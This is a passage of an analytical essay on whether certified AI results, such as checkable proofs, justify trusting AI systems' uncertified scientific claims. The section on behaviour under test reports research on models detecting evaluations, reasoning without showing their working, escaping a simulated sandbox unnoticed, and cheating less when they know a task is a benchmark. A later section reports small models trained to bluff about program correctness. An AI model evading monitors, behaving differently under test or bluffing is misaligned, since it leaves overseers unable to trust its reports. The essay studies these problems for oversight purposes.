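Researchers could compare the substitutes for certificates on a single set of AI-generated claims. They might collect 300 claims from materials science, structural biology and molecular biology, then spoil 100 of them by swapping samples, inventing data or rewriting the hypothesis to fit the result. Separate teams would each apply one substitute without knowing which claims were spoiled. Two independent laboratories would repeat all the experiments to identify any claims that were wrong from the start.

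The researchers would record how many bad claims each substitute caught, how many good ones it rejected, and how much time and money it took. With 100 spoiled claims, a measured detection rate of 80% would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a good method from a poor one. If a second instrument caught nearly all the misidentified materials, overseers could reserve full replication for the most important claims. If only replication caught them, laboratories would need far more capacity before they could rely on discoveries as fast as AI produces them.

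AI reviewers could read papers based on the same 300 claims. A reviewer that caught most of the spoiled ones and rejected few good ones would be a useful first filter. The researchers would have to keep inventing new kinds of flaw, because developers might train future reviewers or writers on the old ones.

ART is a good case for a registered prediction because nobody yet knows what it does. Anthropic and Mestre's team could each register a prediction of what happens to an infection when the enzyme, the partner gene or the array is missing, and an outside laboratory could then remove each in turn. A neutral expert could also compare Mestre's dated drafts with the agents' logs. This would show how closely the two findings match, but not whether Claude had learned from his work. To test that, Anthropic could repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded any of it. The older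 model might not be capable enough to carry out the search, but if it found ART, it would have done so without his help.

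## Whether trust in certified results extends to uncertified ones

Nobody can attach a proof to a claim about what an enzyme does, but the AI systems that make such claims also write proofs that a computer can check. If certificates in mathematics made the same systems easier to oversee in biology, they would be useful far beyond the fields that have them. Certificates might make oversight easier by freeing reviewers' time, giving a system a track record, or training it in habits that persist when no one can check its answers.

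### Reviewers' time

Suppose an institute receives 1,000 AI-generated results and has 200 hours to review them, or 12 minutes for each. If 600 of the results come with certificates, and a reviewer needs three minutes to confirm that each certified statement is the right one, those 600 take 30 hours. The remaining 170 hours leave 25.5 minutes for each of the other 400 results, about twice as long as before.

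The gain disappears if certificates merely prompt more output. If producers submit 2,400 certified results instead of 600, checking their formulations takes 120 hours, and the 400 uncertified results are back to 12 minutes each. If both kinds of result double, each uncertified one gets 10.5 minutes. Such growth could easily happen, since submissions to arXiv doubled in two years. Without certificates, however, 2,000 results would get only six minutes each, so certificates would still help if the growth had other causes.

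Reviewers also specialise. Suppose 120 of the 200 hours come from mathematicians, who review the 600 results that can have certificates, and 80 come from biologists, who review the other 400. Certificates then free 90 hours of the mathematicians' time, but the biologists still have 12 minutes per result. The freed time is more likely to go to uncertified claims when the same expert reviews both kinds. For example, a physicist who doesn't have to check an energy calculation can spend longer on the choice of model.

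Three minutes is also optimistic for a new kind of certificate, like the ones that Colbrook had to audit line by line.

### Track records

People often judge work they can't check by its author's record on work they can check. If an AI system has produced 300 claimed proofs and all of them were correct, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such claims is below 1%. It would be surprising if the same system were much less reliable on chemistry claims that we can't check.

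This argument works only if the record includes failures, because a sound checker makes every system's accepted results look equally good. A careless system more often announces a proof that the checker then rejects. An overseer would want to count these rejections, along with false labels like the one ChatGPT gave Colbrook's eleventh eigenvalue. A company that publishes only the proofs that passed leaves out these failures.

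Even a complete record covers only the skills that the certified tasks require. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on scientific advances from 2024 to 2026. GPT-5.4 correctly chose which technical approach would lead to an advance 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen by a given date 49.1% of the time, compared with 57% for always answering "no". Newer models may do better at both tasks, but these results show that skill at one can be poor evidence of skill at the other. *SciPredict* (2026) also found that models were severely miscalibrated when predicting the results of experiments published after their training, so their stated confidence was a poor guide to how often they were right.

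### Behaviour under test

A system might also be careful only when it expects its work to be checked. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

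Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve competition problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. An overseer who relies on reading a model's reasoning may therefore see less of it.

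AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models did so in below 15% of attempts. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

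These results show that models often suspect a test and are getting better at acting unnoticed, but not that they behave worse when they think nobody is watching. The evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

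Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line revealed what the benchmark measured.

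Developers could help by publishing more. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

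None of these experiments tested whether a model reports scientific findings accurately. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations that come closer to scientific work, in which models assist with AI safety research. In science, though, a system often doesn't need to detect a test, because the request itself can make it obvious that a checker will read the answer. This is true of a request for a Lean proof but not of a request for a hypothesis about an enzyme.

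Overseers could measure how much a system's error rate depends on whether it must supply a certificate. They could give it 1,000 optimisation problems, ask for a certificate with half of them and only an answer to the rest, and then work out all the correct answers themselves. If the system's first answers were wrong 2% of the time when it had to supply a certificate and 10% of the time when it didn't, the first error rate would understate the second by a factor of five. Part of the gap might arise because writing a certificate helps the system detect its own mistakes, but its certified record would still be a misleading guide to its uncertified answers.

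### Training with verifiable rewards

Developers train many AI systems on tasks that a program can grade, a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model attempts each problem several times, and the program scores each attempt, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. A certificate checker can supply the reward, so new kinds of certificate would allow new kinds of training.

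In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how far the gains spread. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised mathematics, and a program checked its answers. Another practised open-ended conversation, and an AI model trained on human preferences scored its replies. The table gives the copies' scores in per cent.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science questions (GPQA) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
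|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, scored by an AI model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved the model's programming and also helped with conversation, but it didn't improve its answers to the science questions. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored 50.0 on science but only 65.0 on conversation. The conversation scores come from an AI judge's preferences, so they don't show whether the models' uncheckable claims became more accurate.

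### Confidence

The usual reward is zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how this reward affects a model's stated confidence. They trained a small model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, then calculated its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and the share of answers it got right.

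On the kind of question used in training, the model's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. An overseer who looked only at the checked tasks would have concluded that the model's confidence had become more reliable, although it had become less reliable on the other six sets.

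Damani and colleagues then changed the reward. The model also had to state a confidence q between 0 and 1, and received

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 if the model states 70% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%. When q equals p, the average reward is p², so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Training with this reward cut the calibration error to 0.03 on the trained questions and 0.21 on the others, with almost the same accuracy on the trained ones.

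Other experiments also indicate that training has to aim for good calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), ordinary RLVR on mathematics raised a measure of overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362 on mathematics itself. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise finds that rewarding correct answers doesn't produce calibration. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model trained on forecasting questions drawn from the news became better calibrated, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of question.

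Calibration alone is not enough. If half of a set of hypotheses are true, a model that gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose between them. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) separated calibration from the ability to rank hypotheses. They asked models to judge hypotheses about drug effects, cancer cells and human genetics from the results of related experiments. When a true hypothesis was paired with a false one, Claude Opus 5 gave the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time. But its probabilities were so badly calibrated that its overall score was no better than if it had answered 50% every time.

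Training on outcomes improved both calibration and the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Igoe and colleagues then trained a model on two of the fields and tested it on the third, where it kept between 26% and 70% of the performance of a model trained on all three. Its calibration carried over, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. An overseer could therefore use such a model in a new field to estimate how many claims were false, but not to identify which ones. Since skill transfers so poorly from one part of biology to another, there is little reason to expect it to transfer better from mathematics.

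### Admitting ignorance

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether models admit that a question has no answer. They removed or blurred a key fact in mathematics problems, so that the right response was "I don't know". After ordinary RLVR, one of their models gave that response to only 2% of these problems, and to 9% of unanswerable factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" When they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, the figures rose to 90% and 99%, but the model's accuracy on school-level problems fell from 90% to 85%.

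The training problems were all mathematical, so a habit of admitting ignorance seems to have spread to factual questions. But the answerable questions in the test were all mathematical too, so a model could have scored 100% by refusing every factual question. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could distinguish factual questions it could answer from those it couldn't. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar effect. Models trained on short answers learned to decline 20–30% of the questions in a test of longer factual writing, instead of making unsupported claims.

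Scientific work often mixes claims that have certificates with claims that don't, and training on the mixture can teach a model to bluff. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked small models whether a program was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input that made the program fail, and it received a reward r if a test confirmed the failure. No test can prove a program correct, so a model that answered "correct" received a fixed reward b whether or not the answer was true.

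If a program has a bug and the model can demonstrate it with probability p, honesty earns an average reward of pr, while bluffing always earns b. Honesty should therefore survive training if pr is greater than b. For example, if p is 0.7 and r is 1, honesty earns 0.7 on average, which is more than bluffing earns if b is 0.5 but less if b is 0.8.

This rule did well in seven sets of experiments, which also covered logic puzzles and school mathematics. No training run with pr above b ended with the model bluffing nearly every time, while most runs with pr well below b did. Some runs with pr just below b recovered because practice had raised p. But even when pr was three times b, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In some logic puzzles where a model had learned to bluff, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the right answer from its internal activity, so the model was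 not simply ignorant.

These were small models with artificial rewards, but the problem could arise wherever a developer rewards plausible answers that nobody can check. A system trained this way could produce excellent certificates and still make confident but unfounded claims about everything else. An overseer who wants to trust a system's uncertified claims because of its certified record should ask how the developer rewarded those claims.

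### An experiment on transfer

The experiments so far mostly use small models and questions with known answers. Igoe and colleagues took their hypotheses from published data, which models may have already seen. Researchers could avoid this by using experiments that nobody has finished. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained models on events whose outcomes became known later, and found that this improved their forecasts more than better prompting did.

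Researchers could test transfer from certified work by training three copies of one capable model with equal computing. The first would practise tasks with certificates for the ordinary reward. The second would practise the same tasks for Damani and colleagues' reward. The third would practise conversation, because Yin and colleagues found that this can improve reasoning without a checker. All three, and an untrained copy, would then state the probability that each of 2,000 planned experiments in chemistry and biology would confirm its hypothesis. A third party would keep the predictions until the laboratories had finished.

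With 2,000 experiments, the researchers could easily distinguish 65% accuracy from 60%, since the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points. If the copies trained on certified tasks ranked the hypotheses better than the other two, a good certified record would be some reason to trust a system's uncertified claims. If the conversation copy did equally well, the improvement would be due to extra training in general. The researchers could also mix complete questions with ones missing a vital detail, to test whether the models admit ignorance only when they should.

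### A shift towards certifiable questions

If skill at certified tasks transfers poorly to uncertified ones, AI systems will improve fastest on questions that have checkers, and researchers may shift towards those questions. The evidence for such a shift is indirect. Yin and colleagues note that developers use RLVR most prominently in mathematics, and many of the most publicised AI results of 2026 were proofs. This shows where AI companies have put their effort, but it doesn't show that scientists have dropped other questions. The growing backlogs of untested hypotheses also suggest that ideas without certificates are plentiful.

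The focus of research could also shift within one project. A physicist who wants to know whether a model superconducts may find that only its energy can be tightly certified, and publish that instead. Each such paper would be sound, but the original question would get less attention than it deserved.

Defenders of certificates can reply that scientists have always favoured tractable questions. The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble", and geneticists studied fruit flies partly because they breed quickly. That choice worked well because flies and people share many genes. Whether questions with certifiable answers are as good a choice depends on how closely they resemble the ones scientists care about.

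The share of uncertified results could fall without any loss of uncertified work. If a field's certified results rose from 100 to 1,000 a year while its uncertified ones stayed at 100, the uncertified share would drop from 50% to 9%. Funders could learn more by tracking the people, money and laboratory time that go to questions that have no certificate.
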